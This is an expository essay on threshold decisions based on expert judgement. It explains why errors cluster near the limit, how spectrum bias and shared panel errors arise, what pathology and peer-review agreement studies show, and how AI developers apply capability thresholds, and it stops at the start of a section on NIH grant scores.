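# Threshold decisions when expert judgement is reliable only for clear cases

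## What a threshold decision asks of an expert

A threshold decision is a choice between two actions that depends on whether some quantity is above or below a limit. A regulator lets a factory discharge waste water if the mercury in it stays under a set concentration. An airline grounds an aircraft if a crack in the wing has grown too long. An AI company adds safeguards to a new model if the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Sometimes a measurement is nearly enough to decide, but often the evidence is incomplete and the decision-maker asks an expert to weigh it.

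Experts may judge clear cases well and borderline cases badly. A case is borderline if it is close enough to the threshold that an error of the expert's usual size could put it on the wrong side. Few people need help with clear cases, so experts may be less reliable where decision-makers most want advice. If experts are right about clear cases but close to chance at the threshold, can their judgement still support a yes-or-no decision?

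### Limit and cut-off

An expert usually has to base a yes-or-no decision on evidence that comes in degrees. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate the problem with glaucoma, an eye disease that tends to go with high pressure inside the eye. In their invented figures, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading below 10 can come only from a healthy eye and a reading above 40 only from a diseased one, but anything in between can come from either. To act consistently, the doctor picks a cutoff, say 30, and treats every eye at or above it as diseased. Wherever she sets the cutoff, she will misclassify some eyes in the overlap. CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California, observes that when algorithms score air passengers for extra screening, the scores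 of dangerous and harmless people will also overlap, however accurate the algorithm.

In the glaucoma example, a patient either has the disease or doesn't, and only the evidence is a matter of degree. In the mercury example, the amount of mercury is also a matter of degree. Someone has drawn a line on a continuous scale, and a sample just above the line hardly differs from one just below it. Limits on crack length or on what an AI model can do are like the mercury limit.

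The decision then involves two numbers that are easy to confuse. The limit is the true level of the quantity at which a different action becomes right. The cut-off is the judged score or probability at which the decision-maker acts, and it need not equal the limit. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide to testing items against specifications from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), makes this distinction for measurements. A "tolerance limit" bounds the permissible true values, and an "acceptance limit" bounds the permissible measured values. One example in the guide is a sample of industrial waste water that may contain at most 10 nanograms of dissolved mercury per litre. Laboratory staff can only infer the true concentration from an instrument reading, so a cautious laboratory might pass only samples that read 9 or less. The limit is still 10, the cut-off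 is 9, and the difference between them is a safety margin, which measurement specialists call a guard band.

The decision-maker can make two kinds of error. A missed crossing means treating a case as below the limit when it is above, and a false alarm is the reverse. Doctors call these false negatives and false positives. Moving the cut-off makes one error rarer and the other more common. Swets and colleagues give illustrative numbers for mammography. If radiologists act whenever the estimated probability of cancer exceeds 5%, they might catch 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. With a cut-off of 2%, they might catch 95 and wrongly alarm 50.

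The radiologists' skill need not differ between those two results. If the scores of sick and healthy women follow normal curves of equal width, the first pair of rates implies that the two averages lie 1.68 standard deviations apart, and the second pair implies 1.64. These distances are so close that a different cut-off could explain nearly all of the difference between the results.

An expert who is asked only for "above" or "below" has to apply her own cut-off, and the listener cannot tell how much of her answer comes from the evidence and how much from her willingness to raise an alarm. Two experts who read the evidence identically may give opposite answers. An expert who is asked for an estimate or a probability instead can leave the cut-off to whoever is responsible for the consequences. In the OIML guide, too, the choice of tolerance and acceptance limits is a business or policy decision.

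### Calibration and discrimination

Once experts state probabilities, we can check them against what turns out to be true. Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a calibrated expert gives a 70% chance of lying above the limit to a group of cases, 70% of them do lie above it. Discrimination is the ability to rank cases so that those above the limit tend to get higher probabilities than those below it. Its usual measure runs from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect discrimination. Swets and colleagues explain this measure as the share of pairs an expert gets right when shown one randomly chosen case of each kind and asked which is the positive one.

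An expert can have either quality without the other. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* that discrimination does not change under any transformation of the forecasts that keeps their order. If a calibrated expert halves all her probabilities, she still ranks the cases the same way but is no longer calibrated. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* compares four prediction models that all score 0.75 on discrimination, for an event that happens to 20% of patients. One is well calibrated, one overstates the risk, and two understate it, one of them severely. Conversely, a forecaster who gives every patient in that population a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell any patient from any other.

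In a threshold decision, discrimination determines how good a balance between missed crossings and false alarms any cut-off can achieve, while calibration determines whether the decision-maker can find the right cut-off from the expert's numbers. Poor calibration is easier to correct than poor discrimination if there is a record of outcomes. For example, if an expert's "90%" has meant 70% in the past, the decision-maker can read it as 70% from now on. This correction is not possible where outcomes are rare or nobody ever learns them.

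### Two readings of "reliable at the extremes"

Saying that experts are reliable at the extremes can mean that they correctly classify cases that are truly far from the threshold, or that they are right when they say they are extremely confident. Evidence for the first claim is often mistaken for evidence for the second.

The difference is one of what we hold fixed. Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, start from the joint distribution of forecasts and observations, that is, from how often each forecast goes together with each outcome. Writing *f* for the forecast and *x* for what happens, one can split it in two ways:

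p(f, x) = p(x | f) · p(f) = p(f | x) · p(x)

Calibration concerns p(x | f), the probability of each outcome given the forecast, while p(f | x) is the probability of each forecast given the outcome. The same distinction applies to a graded quantity. The claim about cases far from the limit concerns p(f | x), because it sorts cases by their true value, and the claim about confident statements concerns p(x | f).

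Suppose an expert judges 200 cases, 100 clear and 100 borderline. She gets every clear case right and half of the borderline ones, and says she is 95% sure each time. On the first reading, she is perfectly reliable at the extremes. But the decision-maker is given the same 95% confidence for all 200 verdicts, and only 150 of them, or 75%, are right. This figure also depends on the mix of cases. If 180 of the 200 had been borderline, only 110 of her verdicts would have been right, or 55%, with no change in her skill.

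A second expert sees the same 200 cases. He says he is 95% sure of 40 clear ones, is right about 38 of them, and gives even odds on the other 160. Sixty of those 160 were also clear, so on the first reading he does poorly. But his confident judgements are right as often as he says, so the decision-maker can act on those 40 and knows that the rest are unsettled.

A decision-maker sees the expert's statement but not the truth. Researchers who test experts can look up the right answers afterwards and sort the cases into clear and borderline. Nobody can do that when the decision is made, or they wouldn't need the expert. So accuracy on clear cases helps only if experts can also tell which cases are borderline, and say so. If they can do both, the second kind of reliability follows. If they don't identify the borderline cases, the decision-maker can't distinguish correct verdicts on clear cases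 from verdicts near the threshold that are no better than chance.

Professional forecasters do not always manage this. Dimitriadis and colleagues compare four sets of day-ahead probabilities for solar flares of class C1.0 or stronger (a threshold on a continuous scale of X-ray brightness) for 2016 and 2017. One of the scoring rules they use, the logarithmic score, gives an infinite penalty only when a forecaster assigned zero probability to something that then happened. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts received this penalty, so the agency was certain and wrong at least once. A single such error makes the penalty infinite, so the score does not show how many there were.

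### Capability thresholds for AI models

Developers of the most advanced AI models now face decisions of this form with each new model. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own rules require stronger safeguards. This threshold corresponds to the limit, and the test result or expert estimate on which the company acts corresponds to the cut-off. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, reports in its brief *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that its member companies' thresholds for biology all centre on whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with the other resources open to them. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced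 the associated risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards while it is still in development. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains that companies set thresholds on capability because it is easier to evaluate than risk. Capability is an imperfect stand-in, because the risk people care about also depends on how many malicious actors there are, what they are willing to do and how well society has prepared.

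The evidence about capability is also mostly indirect, because no company can test a model by giving it to a would-be terrorist. Evaluators instead set the model questions and laboratory-style tasks, ask biosafety specialists to probe it, or run uplift studies, which test how much better people do with the model than without it. None of these methods directly shows whether someone could carry out an attack. An amateur who gets good advice from a model may still lack a laboratory and dangerous materials, for instance. The Frontier Model Forum considers it unlikely that any single evaluation will settle whether a model has crossed the threshold. It recommends combining several sources of evidence but acknowledges that the right combination remains unclear. It also leaves each developer to judge what "significant" means, so the threshold itself is uncertain, as well as whether the model has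 reached it. An assessment may therefore not produce a definite yes or no. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in its then-unreleased model GPT-6 Astra.

### A numerical example

One set of numbers is enough to show how the various remedies work. Let the quantity run along a scale of points, with the limit at 50. At a true value above 50 the cautious action is right, and below 50 the ordinary one. The expert does not see the true value. She reports a judged score, which equals the true value plus an error:

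judged score = true value + error

Her errors are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. She therefore doesn't tend to score too high or too low, and about two in three of her judgements fall within 10 points of the truth. Her errors have the same spread across the whole scale, so if she is less reliable near 50, it is because the limit is there, not because those cases are harder to score.

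The penalty is 20 units for a missed crossing, 1 for a false alarm and 0 for a correct decision. The 20-to-1 ratio is an assumption, chosen to represent situations in which overlooking a danger is much worse than taking an unnecessary precaution, and nobody has measured it for any real decision. The penalties also ignore the size of the error. Missing a case at 51 is penalised as heavily as missing one at 90, which is harsh on errors close to the limit.

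The probability that a case's true value is above 50 depends on both the expert's score and how common the different true values are. A case scored 55 is less likely to be above 50 if it comes from a population where almost every case is below 40. The simplest assumption is that, before the expert gives a score, every true value in the relevant range is equally likely.

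## Why errors gather near the limit

Suppose the decision-maker in the numerical example acts at 50, so that the cut-off and the limit coincide. A case with a true value of 55 then gets the wrong verdict only if the expert's error is −5 or lower. Her errors have a standard deviation of 10, so this happens often. A case at 70 gets the wrong verdict only if her error is −20 or lower, and she rarely errs by that much. In general:

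chance of a wrong verdict = Φ(−d / e)

Here *d* is the distance between the true value and the limit, *e* is the standard deviation of the expert's errors, and Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a normal distribution below a given number of standard deviations from its mean. With the limit at 50 and *e* at 10, the chance of a wrong verdict is 50% for a case at 50, 31% at 55, 16% at 60 and 2% at 70. The chances are the same at equal distances below the limit.

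Although the expert is equally precise at every point on the scale, an error of 8 points can reverse the verdict at 55 but not at 70. A vague limit would add another source of error.

The formula starts from the true value, but the decision-maker knows only the score. If all true values in the relevant range are equally likely beforehand, the same figures apply when starting from the score. A score of 55 then means a 31% chance that the true value is below 50, and a score of 70 means a 2% chance.

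The exact percentages depend on the normal curve, but error rates would fall with distance from the limit under any curve, as long as the expert's errors behave alike across the scale. A case further from the limit needs a larger error to end up on the wrong side, and errors of at least 10 points, for example, can't be more frequent than errors of at least 5 points, which include them. A consistent bias can shift where the worst results fall. If the expert tends to score 5 points too low, she is right only half the time on cases at 55, and less often than that on cases between 50 and 55. She would call a case at 52 "below" 62% of the time. But she would raise fewer false alarms, erring on 16% of cases at 45 instead of 31%.

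### The same curve in psychology

Psychologists have studied judgements of this kind since the nineteenth century. In a typical experiment, someone repeatedly compares a weight with a standard one and says whether it is heavier. The share of "heavier" answers, plotted against the true weight, forms an S-shaped curve called the psychometric function. For the expert in the example, the share of "above" verdicts is 2% when the true value is 30, 50% when it is 50, and 98% when it is 70.

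The midpoint of the curve shows where the expert switches from "below" to "above", and its steepness shows the size of her errors. If she became more willing to raise an alarm, the curve would shift left without changing shape, and if she became less precise, it would flatten. Testing an expert on cases with known true values can therefore measure her caution and her precision separately, which a single percentage of correct answers cannot do.

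Signal detection theory measures how well an expert can tell two kinds of case apart by comparing the scores she gives them. If she scored many cases with a true value of 45, her scores would form a normal curve centred on 45, and her scores for cases at 55 would form another centred on 55. The measure, called d-prime, is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 10, d-prime is 1 for cases at 45 and 55, and 4 for cases at 30 and 70.

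Discrimination, the share of pairs that an expert ranks correctly, depends on which cases she sees. Given one case at 45 and one at 55, she scores the case at 55 higher 76% of the time. Given cases at 30 and 70, she scores the case at 70 higher 99.8% of the time.

### How the mix of cases changes an accuracy figure

An expert's overall error rate is an average over all the cases she judges, so it depends on how many of them lie near the limit. A simple formula describes this dependence if the true values follow a normal curve centred on the limit, with standard deviation *s*:

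overall error rate = arctan(e / s) / π

If we measure each case's distance from the limit in units of *s* and each error in units of *e*, the two quantities are independent and follow the same standard normal curve. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud of points that is equally dense in every direction. A verdict is wrong if the error points towards the limit and is larger than the case's distance from it. The wrong verdicts fill two wedges on opposite sides of the centre, each with an angle of arctan(e/s). Because the cloud is round, the share of verdicts that are wrong equals the wedges' share of the full circle, which is arctan(e/s)/π.

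The expert in the example errs on 10% of cases if the true values have a spread of 30 points, on 25% if the spread is 10, and on 35% if it is 5. Someone who saw only these error rates might think they came from three different experts.

The 10% error rate is an average, and the rate varies widely between cases. With a spread of 30, about 26% of cases lie within 10 points of the limit. The expert gets 32% of these wrong and under 3% of the rest, so about four-fifths of her errors occur within 10 points of the limit.

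Often, most cases are well below the limit, and then overall accuracy can improve while the expert becomes worse at catching crossings. With a limit of 50 and a spread of 10, moving the average case from 50 down to 30 leaves only about 2% of cases above the limit, most of them barely above it. The expert's overall error rate falls from 25% to 7%, because the many cases far below 50 are easy. But she now misses 36% of the cases above the limit instead of 25%. If crossings are rare, high overall accuracy may be a poor guide to how many of them an expert would catch.

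### Spectrum bias

In medicine, this problem is called spectrum bias. The physicians David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein observed in 1978 that a study can misrepresent how a test will perform in practice if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. For example, a study that compares severely ill patients with healthy volunteers leaves out the people doctors find hardest to classify.

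Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, attribute the effect to the same two causes combined in the numerical example, a disease that varies by degree and a test with some error. They prefer the term "spectrum effect" because performance varies between groups of patients. An accuracy figure from severely ill patients and healthy volunteers may be correct for those people and misleading only when applied to others.

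Their simulations show how large the difference can be. In one simulated population, the patients' true values form a single bell-shaped curve. In another, they form two humps with few people in between. When 20% of people have the disease, the test detects 85% of sick people and clears 95% of healthy ones in the first population, compared with 98% and 99% in the second. These figures imply that the test misclassifies about 7% of the first population and 1% of the second.

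The choice of accuracy figures matters to a doctor who has to act on a test result. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a family doctor who is considering a test for bacterial infection. About 10% of his patients with cold-like symptoms have such an infection. In a study of 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 people from an orthopaedic clinic, the test classifies 97% of each group correctly. Based on those figures, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection. In a study of the general population, the test detects 72% of infections and clears 92% of uninfected people, so a positive result means a 50% chance of infection.

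The effect also appears in real data. In *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021) compared several coronavirus antibody tests on blood samples from 856 residents of a German county. Their reference standard was a laboratory measurement of how strongly each sample neutralised the virus. They then removed the 241 samples with intermediate values and repeated the comparison on the remaining 615 clear-cut ones. They had fixed the range to remove in advance and ran the analysis only once, so they could not have searched for a range that gave a striking result.

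Without the intermediate samples, the share of positive samples detected rose from 85% to 96% for one test and from 89% to 98% for another. The share of negative samples that these tests cleared hardly changed, probably because most people without neutralising antibodies had never caught the virus and so were far from the limit. Leaving out the intermediate samples also hid a difference between two tests made by Roche, which detected 97% and 94% of all positive samples but both detected nearly all of the clear-cut ones.

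It is less clear how often the effect matters in practice. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a statistically significant link between a test's accuracy and how common the disease was among the people studied. For each percentage point increase in the share of people with the disease, the share of healthy people that the tests cleared was 0.1 to 0.5 points lower. The direction of this change fits the numerical example, where moving the average case towards the limit also puts more of the cases below the limit close enough to it to be misjudged. But the share of people with a disease is only a rough guide to how many are near the limit, so these analyses may miss some of the effect.

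*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a much larger difference in a meta-analysis of magnetic resonance imaging for ruptured silicone breast implants. Measured accuracy was 14 times higher in studies that included patients with symptoms of a rupture. This is presumably an odds ratio, since the percentage of correct answers could hardly increase that much. By contrast, *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* reports that leaving out four studies with control patients not suspected of having the disease did not materially change the test's estimated accuracy. But only five studies remained, and their estimate of the share of infections detected ranged from 59% to 92%, so a sizeable effect could have gone unnoticed.

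Human judgement can show the same pattern. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* examines a laboratory study in which trained evaluators were worse at recognising drug use after a low dose than after a high one, for every drug given at different doses.

### What a good average record licenses

Suppose the limit is 50, and an expert who has been right in 90% of past cases gives a new case a score of 52. Before she scored it, 90% was a reasonable estimate of her chance of being right, provided the new case came from the same mix as the old ones. But a score of 52 means the case is probably near the limit. If true values have a spread of 30 around the limit and her errors have a spread of 10, there is a 42% chance that the true value is below 50. Her verdict of "above" therefore has a 58% chance of being right, which is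 compatible with her record.

Her record is still useful to someone who knows which cases produced it. Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of her error size, *e* = *s* × tan(π × error rate). If she misjudged 10% of cases with a spread of 30, her errors have a standard deviation of about 10 points. If the spread was only 3, the standard deviation is about 1 point. An expert with 10-point errors would misjudge 31% of cases that lie 5 points from the limit, while one with 1-point errors would hardly ever misjudge them.

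Because errors gather near the limit, a better expert can have a worse record. An expert with an error of 5 points who receives only difficult referrals, with a spread of 5 points around the limit, is wrong 25% of the time. An expert with an error of 10 points who receives ordinary cases, with a spread of 30, is wrong only 10% of the time. Anyone choosing between them by past accuracy would pick the less precise one.

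Biedermann (2025), in *Distinguishing exogenously and endogenously defined reliability from individual report accuracy*, makes a related argument about forensic evidence. Studies of fingerprint examiners and similar experts produce average accuracy rates, which can differ from the probability that a particular report is correct. Courts may confuse the two, a mistake he calls the "accuracy fallacy". In his example, an examiner reports a correspondence 90% of the time when two prints have corresponding features and 5% of the time when they don't. If the chance of a correspondence was about 11% before the report, a report of one is right only 69% of the time.

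Biedermann also argues that more testing alone cannot settle how accurate individual reports are, because someone still has to judge whether the case at hand resembles those in the study. Only the case itself is perfectly similar, and there are no data on that. He accepts that average rates can serve as an anchor when nothing better is available. A decision-maker could look only at past cases with similar scores, but this quickly leaves too little data. Of 200 past cases with a spread of 30, the expert would have scored only about ten within 2 points of the limit. Ten verdicts are too few to reliably distinguish an expert who is right half the time in such cases from one who is right 70% of the time.

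### How much a panel of experts can help

When one expert is unreliable near the limit, averaging the scores of several reduces the errors that differ between them but leaves the errors they share. Experts who trained in the same way, read the same documents or rely on the same test results may all score a case too high or too low.

Suppose each expert's error has a shared part with a standard deviation of 6 points and an individual part with a standard deviation of 8. The two parts are independent, so their squares add up, and each expert alone still has an error of √(36 + 64) = 10 points. For the average of *n* experts, the error is:

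√(36 + 64 / n)

The table gives the chance of a wrong verdict for cases at three distances from the limit.

| Number of experts | Error of the average | True value 52 | True value 55 | True value 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 42% | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 7.2 | 39% | 24% | 8% |
| 16 | 6.3 | 38% | 21% | 6% |
| No upper limit | 6.0 | 37% | 20% | 5% |

For a case at 55, averaging the judgements of sixteen experts instead of relying on one reduces the chance of a wrong verdict from 31% to about 21%. Most of the improvement comes from the first few experts, and adding more than sixteen cannot reduce the chance below about 20%. A majority vote does not remove this minimum, because a shared error large enough to push the average across the limit also pushes most of the votes across. If the experts shared no errors and each had an individual error of 10 points, the average of sixteen would be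 wrong only 2% of the time.

Pooling judgements also helps least with the hardest cases. A panel of sixteen cuts the error rate by almost two-thirds for a case at 60, but by only about a tenth for a case at 52. In effect, a panel narrows the borderline range from about 10 points on either side of the limit to about 6, but it does little for cases well inside the narrower range.

Giving experts different evidence can reduce errors more than adding experts. Suppose the same sixteen people are split into two groups of eight, each with its own methods and data, so that the error shared within one group is unrelated to the error shared within the other. The average of the two groups would then misjudge a case at 55 about 14% of the time, compared with 21% for a single panel of sixteen. Two groups rarely work from entirely unrelated evidence, so the gain would usually be smaller.

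Shared errors can also make a panel look more reliable than it is, because disagreement between the experts reflects only their individual errors. A decision-maker who sees sixteen scores with a spread of 8 points might calculate that their average is accurate to within 8/√16 = 2 points. If the average is 55, she would put the chance that the true value is below 50 at 0.6%. If every true value was equally likely beforehand, including the shared error raises that chance to about 21%. More agreement among the experts would make her more confident without reducing the shared error. To estimate that error, she would need to compare the averages of past panels with independently established true values.

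## How experts perform on clear and borderline cases

The calculations so far mostly describe an expert who is right on average and equally precise across the whole scale. Real experts may differ, which we can test by comparing their verdicts with a more reliable answer, or at least with other experts' verdicts. Pathologists, radiologists and scientific reviewers have taken part in such tests.

### Breast biopsies

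Pathologists assign each breast tissue sample to one of several categories. The main ones, from least to most severe, are benign tissue, atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ or DCIS (abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts), and invasive cancer. The tissue varies continuously, and pathologists chose where to draw the boundaries between categories.

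In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (2015), Elmore, Longton and colleagues gave 115 pathologists from eight US states 60 biopsies each, one slide per biopsy. They compared the 6,900 diagnoses with reference diagnoses agreed by three specialists. The pathologists matched the reference for 96% of invasive cancers, 87% of benign samples and 84% of ductal carcinomas in situ, but for only 48% of atypia. *Lost in digitization*, a review of research on digital pathology, cites a breast cancer study with a similar contrast, 94% for invasive cancer and 37% for atypia.

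These percentages make the middle categories look harder than they are. A pathologist can only overrate the severity of a benign sample and only underrate that of an invasive cancer, but can make either mistake with atypia and DCIS. Treating each boundary as a separate yes-or-no question gives a fairer comparison. The table, calculated from Elmore and colleagues' counts, shows how often the pathologists put a sample on the wrong side of each boundary.

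| Reference diagnosis | Benign or atypia? | Atypia or DCIS? | DCIS or invasive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 13% | 3% | 1% |
| Atypia | 35% | 17% | 0.4% |
| DCIS | 6% | 13% | 3% |
| Invasive cancer | 0.5% | 0.5% | 4% |

Errors are most common in the two categories next to each boundary, as we would expect from the numerical example. At the boundary between atypia and DCIS, those two categories account for 60% of the readings and 90% of the errors. The boundaries also differ in difficulty. Pathologists put 16% of all samples on the wrong side of the lowest boundary and under 2% on the wrong side of the highest.

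The pathologists did better than chance even next to a boundary. Their worst result was for atypia at the lowest boundary, where they were right 65% of the time. But each category contains easy and hard samples, and the pathologists may have come closer to chance on the hardest. For example, 27 pathologists read the same sample of atypia, and 9 called it benign, 13 atypia and 5 DCIS.

The reference diagnoses are also least certain for borderline cases. The three specialists' initial, separate diagnoses matched the one they later agreed on for 97% of invasive cancers but only 80% of atypia cases. Elmore and colleagues acknowledge that no one has shown that the specialists' diagnoses predict patients' outcomes better than the other pathologists' do. Some of the apparent errors may therefore be disagreements about where the boundary between categories lies.

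Patients know only the verdict, so they need to know how often each verdict is right. The pathologists called 87% of benign samples benign, but only 68% of their "benign" verdicts matched the reference, mainly because they also called many samples of atypia benign. Atypia made up 30% of the test set but makes up only 4% to 10% of biopsies in practice. If 65% of samples were benign, 7% atypia, 5% DCIS and 23% invasive, and pathologists misread each category as often as they did in the study, about 95% of "benign" verdicts would be right. Only about a third of "atypia" verdicts would be right, because most of the samples they called atypia would be benign.

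Case selection also affects results across studies. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* describes a review of 27 studies of breast diagnosis. In six studies with consecutive, random or stratified samples, pathologists misread between 0% and 3.2% of benign samples as DCIS. In five studies that used only cases sent for a second opinion, the range was 0% to 34.5%. Doctors tend to ask for second opinions on difficult cases, so the wider range probably reflects the spectrum effect.

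### Whether experts recognise borderline cases

The pathologists in the biopsy study had to choose a category for every slide and could not answer "inconclusive", as forensic examiners can. They also rated their confidence and the difficulty of the case, and noted whether they would have wanted a second opinion.

Pathologists were more accurate when they rated themselves as more confident. They placed themselves in the more confident half of a six-point scale for 5,640 readings and matched the reference on 79% of them, compared with 60% of the other 1,260. But because most readings were confident, they still accounted for about 70% of all mismatches.

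Wanting a second opinion was a better warning of a mismatch with the reference. Pathologists wanted one for 36% of the readings, and these contained about 53% of the mismatches. On the remaining readings, they matched the reference 82% of the time, compared with 75% across all readings. They could therefore identify some of the cases they were likely to get wrong, but they didn't want a second opinion for nearly half of the mismatches.

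Another sign of a borderline case is that the same expert judges it differently on another day. In one experiment, 102 radiologists read a set of mammograms and judged whether to call each woman back for more tests. Three to nine months later they read some of the same images again without being told, and typically reversed about one decision in five. In another experiment, 13 radiologists and chiropractors examined 300 X-rays of the lower spine twice, three months apart, and reversed about one decision in eight.

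The more the experts disagreed with one another about an image, the less confident each was in their verdict and the more likely each was to reverse it later, even though none of them knew how the others had voted. For the mammograms, reversal rates varied much more between images than between experts, so the inconsistency depended more on the image than on who was reading it.

The experts evidently had some sense of how difficult a case was. However, all the mammograms that the radiologists read twice came from women without cancer, so their reversals show how they handle possible false alarms, but not whether they would hesitate before missing a cancer.

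### Cases on which most experts are confidently wrong

A simple model of judgement explains both the usefulness of confidence and its main weakness. Suppose an expert notices an odd number of cues in an image, such as the shape and density of a shadow, and follows the majority of them. Her confidence rises with the share of cues that agree. If *P* is her chance of reaching the correct verdict, and she samples the cues afresh on a second look, then:

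chance of contradicting herself = 2 × *P* × (1 − *P*)

She can be right first and wrong later, or wrong first and right later, and each order has probability *P* × (1 − *P*). The table gives the results for an expert who samples five cues.

| Chance that a cue points to the correct answer | Chance of a correct verdict | Chance of contradicting herself |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 11% |
| 60% | 68% | 43% |
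| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 6% | 11% |

The expert is equally consistent in the first and last rows, although her accuracy is completely different. Her average confidence is also the same, because the cues agree with one another to the same degree. Psychologists call cases like those in the last row "wicked" and cases in which most cues point the right way "kind".

The mammogram readings fit this pattern. When most radiologists misjudged an image, those who agreed most strongly were still the most confident and the least likely to change their minds. The spine X-rays suggested the same but included too few wicked cases for a firm conclusion. Confidence therefore seems to reflect how clearly the evidence points in one direction, which is a good guide to the truth only if most cases are kind.

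In the numerical example, wicked cases come from the error that experts share. Suppose a case has a true value of 48, just below the limit of 50, and the experts' shared error has a standard deviation of 6 points, as in the earlier calculation for panels. The shared error will be at least 12 points upwards about 2% of the time. If it is 12 points, the experts' scores will centre on 60, and if their individual errors have a standard deviation of 8 points, 89% of experts will call the case "above". Asking the experts how sure they are, or polling more of them, would not reveal that the case is borderline.

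When experts gave two conflicting verdicts on the same image, choosing the more confident one was still more accurate overall than choosing at random. For wicked cases, the model predicts that this rule will do worse than keeping the first verdict, but it did about equally well. Confidence can help rank the verdicts of experts who do better than chance overall, but it cannot establish that any particular verdict is correct.

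### Conference papers judged twice

Because no reference answer exists for whether a scientific paper deserves acceptance at a conference, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, have tested whether two committees would reach the same verdict. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisit the first experiment, which they ran in 2014. Two committees independently reviewed 166 papers and disagreed on 43, or 26%. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report a larger version from 2021, in which the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%.

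In 2021, about 51% of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other, but only 15% of the papers rejected by one were accepted by the other. This difference follows from the acceptance rate and doesn't show that reviewers are better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. Each committee accepted about 200 papers and rejected about 680, so the same 203 disagreements are a much larger share of the acceptances. If both committees had accepted 23% of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 77% of acceptances and 23% of rejections. Both actual figures are about a third lower.

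NeurIPS gives some accepted papers extra prominence as "spotlights", but committees were no more likely to agree on accepting these than other papers. When one committee chose a paper as a spotlight, the other rejected it 54% of the time, compared with 51% for papers accepted in the ordinary way. Six papers received the highest recommendation, a talk, from one committee, and the other committee accepted all six, but six is too few to show much. Committees also choose spotlights partly for how widely they might appeal, so spotlight status is an imperfect measure of quality.

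Reviewers recognised some of the borderline papers as borderline. The area chairs, who recommend a decision on each paper, could mark a verdict as one that might move up or down. If we count two verdicts as consistent when a marked change would make them match, the rate of disagreement falls from 23% to 16%, a reduction of about three in ten. The reduction is approximate because chairs sometimes changed a verdict without updating the mark.

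Chairs saw more of the papers as borderline after learning that another committee had disagreed. Beygelzimer and colleagues obtained feedback on 99 of the 203 papers on which the two committees reached different decisions. In 48% of the responses, the chair agreed that the paper could have gone either way. In 45%, the chair stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% did the chair think the other committee was right. For 24 papers, the committees reached opposite verdicts even though each was unanimous, so neither had any internal disagreement to suggest that the decision was borderline.

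Reviewers could also flag a paper for a separate ethics review. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Random flagging would produce an overlap of about one paper, so the committees agreed more than chance would predict, but each set still missed most of the papers the other flagged.

### Weak papers and strong papers

Committees can agree without being right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. The two researchers therefore tested the reviewers' scores against a measure from outside the review process, checking seven years later how often other researchers had cited the 2014 papers.

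Among the 414 accepted papers, they found no significant correlation between reviewers' scores and citations (0.05, standard error 0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they traced, the correlation was 0.22 (standard error 0.04). They conclude that the 2014 process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is weak. A correlation of 0.22 means the scores account for about 5% of the variation in the citation measure. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence also could not trace 584 of the rejected papers. If many of these were poor and never appeared anywhere, the true correlation might be higher.

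Part of the difference between accepted and rejected papers may also be a statistical effect, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. If the scores followed a normal curve, this alone would reduce a correlation of 0.22 to about 0.15 among the accepted papers. The observed 0.05 is lower still, so reviewers may really be worse at ranking strong papers, but this evidence is not conclusive. Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, since a careful paper on an unfashionable subject may attract few of them.

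The 2014 scores also show why the committees disagreed so often. Cortes and Lawrence split each score into a part common to all of the paper's reviewers, a part for how generous the reviewer was in general, and a part for that reviewer's own opinion of the paper. After they removed generosity, about half of the remaining variation was common and half was individual opinion. When they simulated committees of three reviewers with independent opinions, a second committee accepted about 63% of the papers that the first had accepted.

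In the real experiments, the figure was about half. Chance could explain the gap in 2014, when the sample was small, but it is a less plausible explanation for 2021, assuming that individual opinion mattered as much in both years. The gap may arise because reviewers on the same committee influence one another during discussion and so share errors that the simulation treats as independent. Area chairs' decisions, which the simulation leaves out, could also add variation.

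### Grant scores and later output

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, asks panels of scientists to score grant applications. It converts the scores into percentiles, with 0 as the best, and generally funds the best-scored applications until the money runs out.

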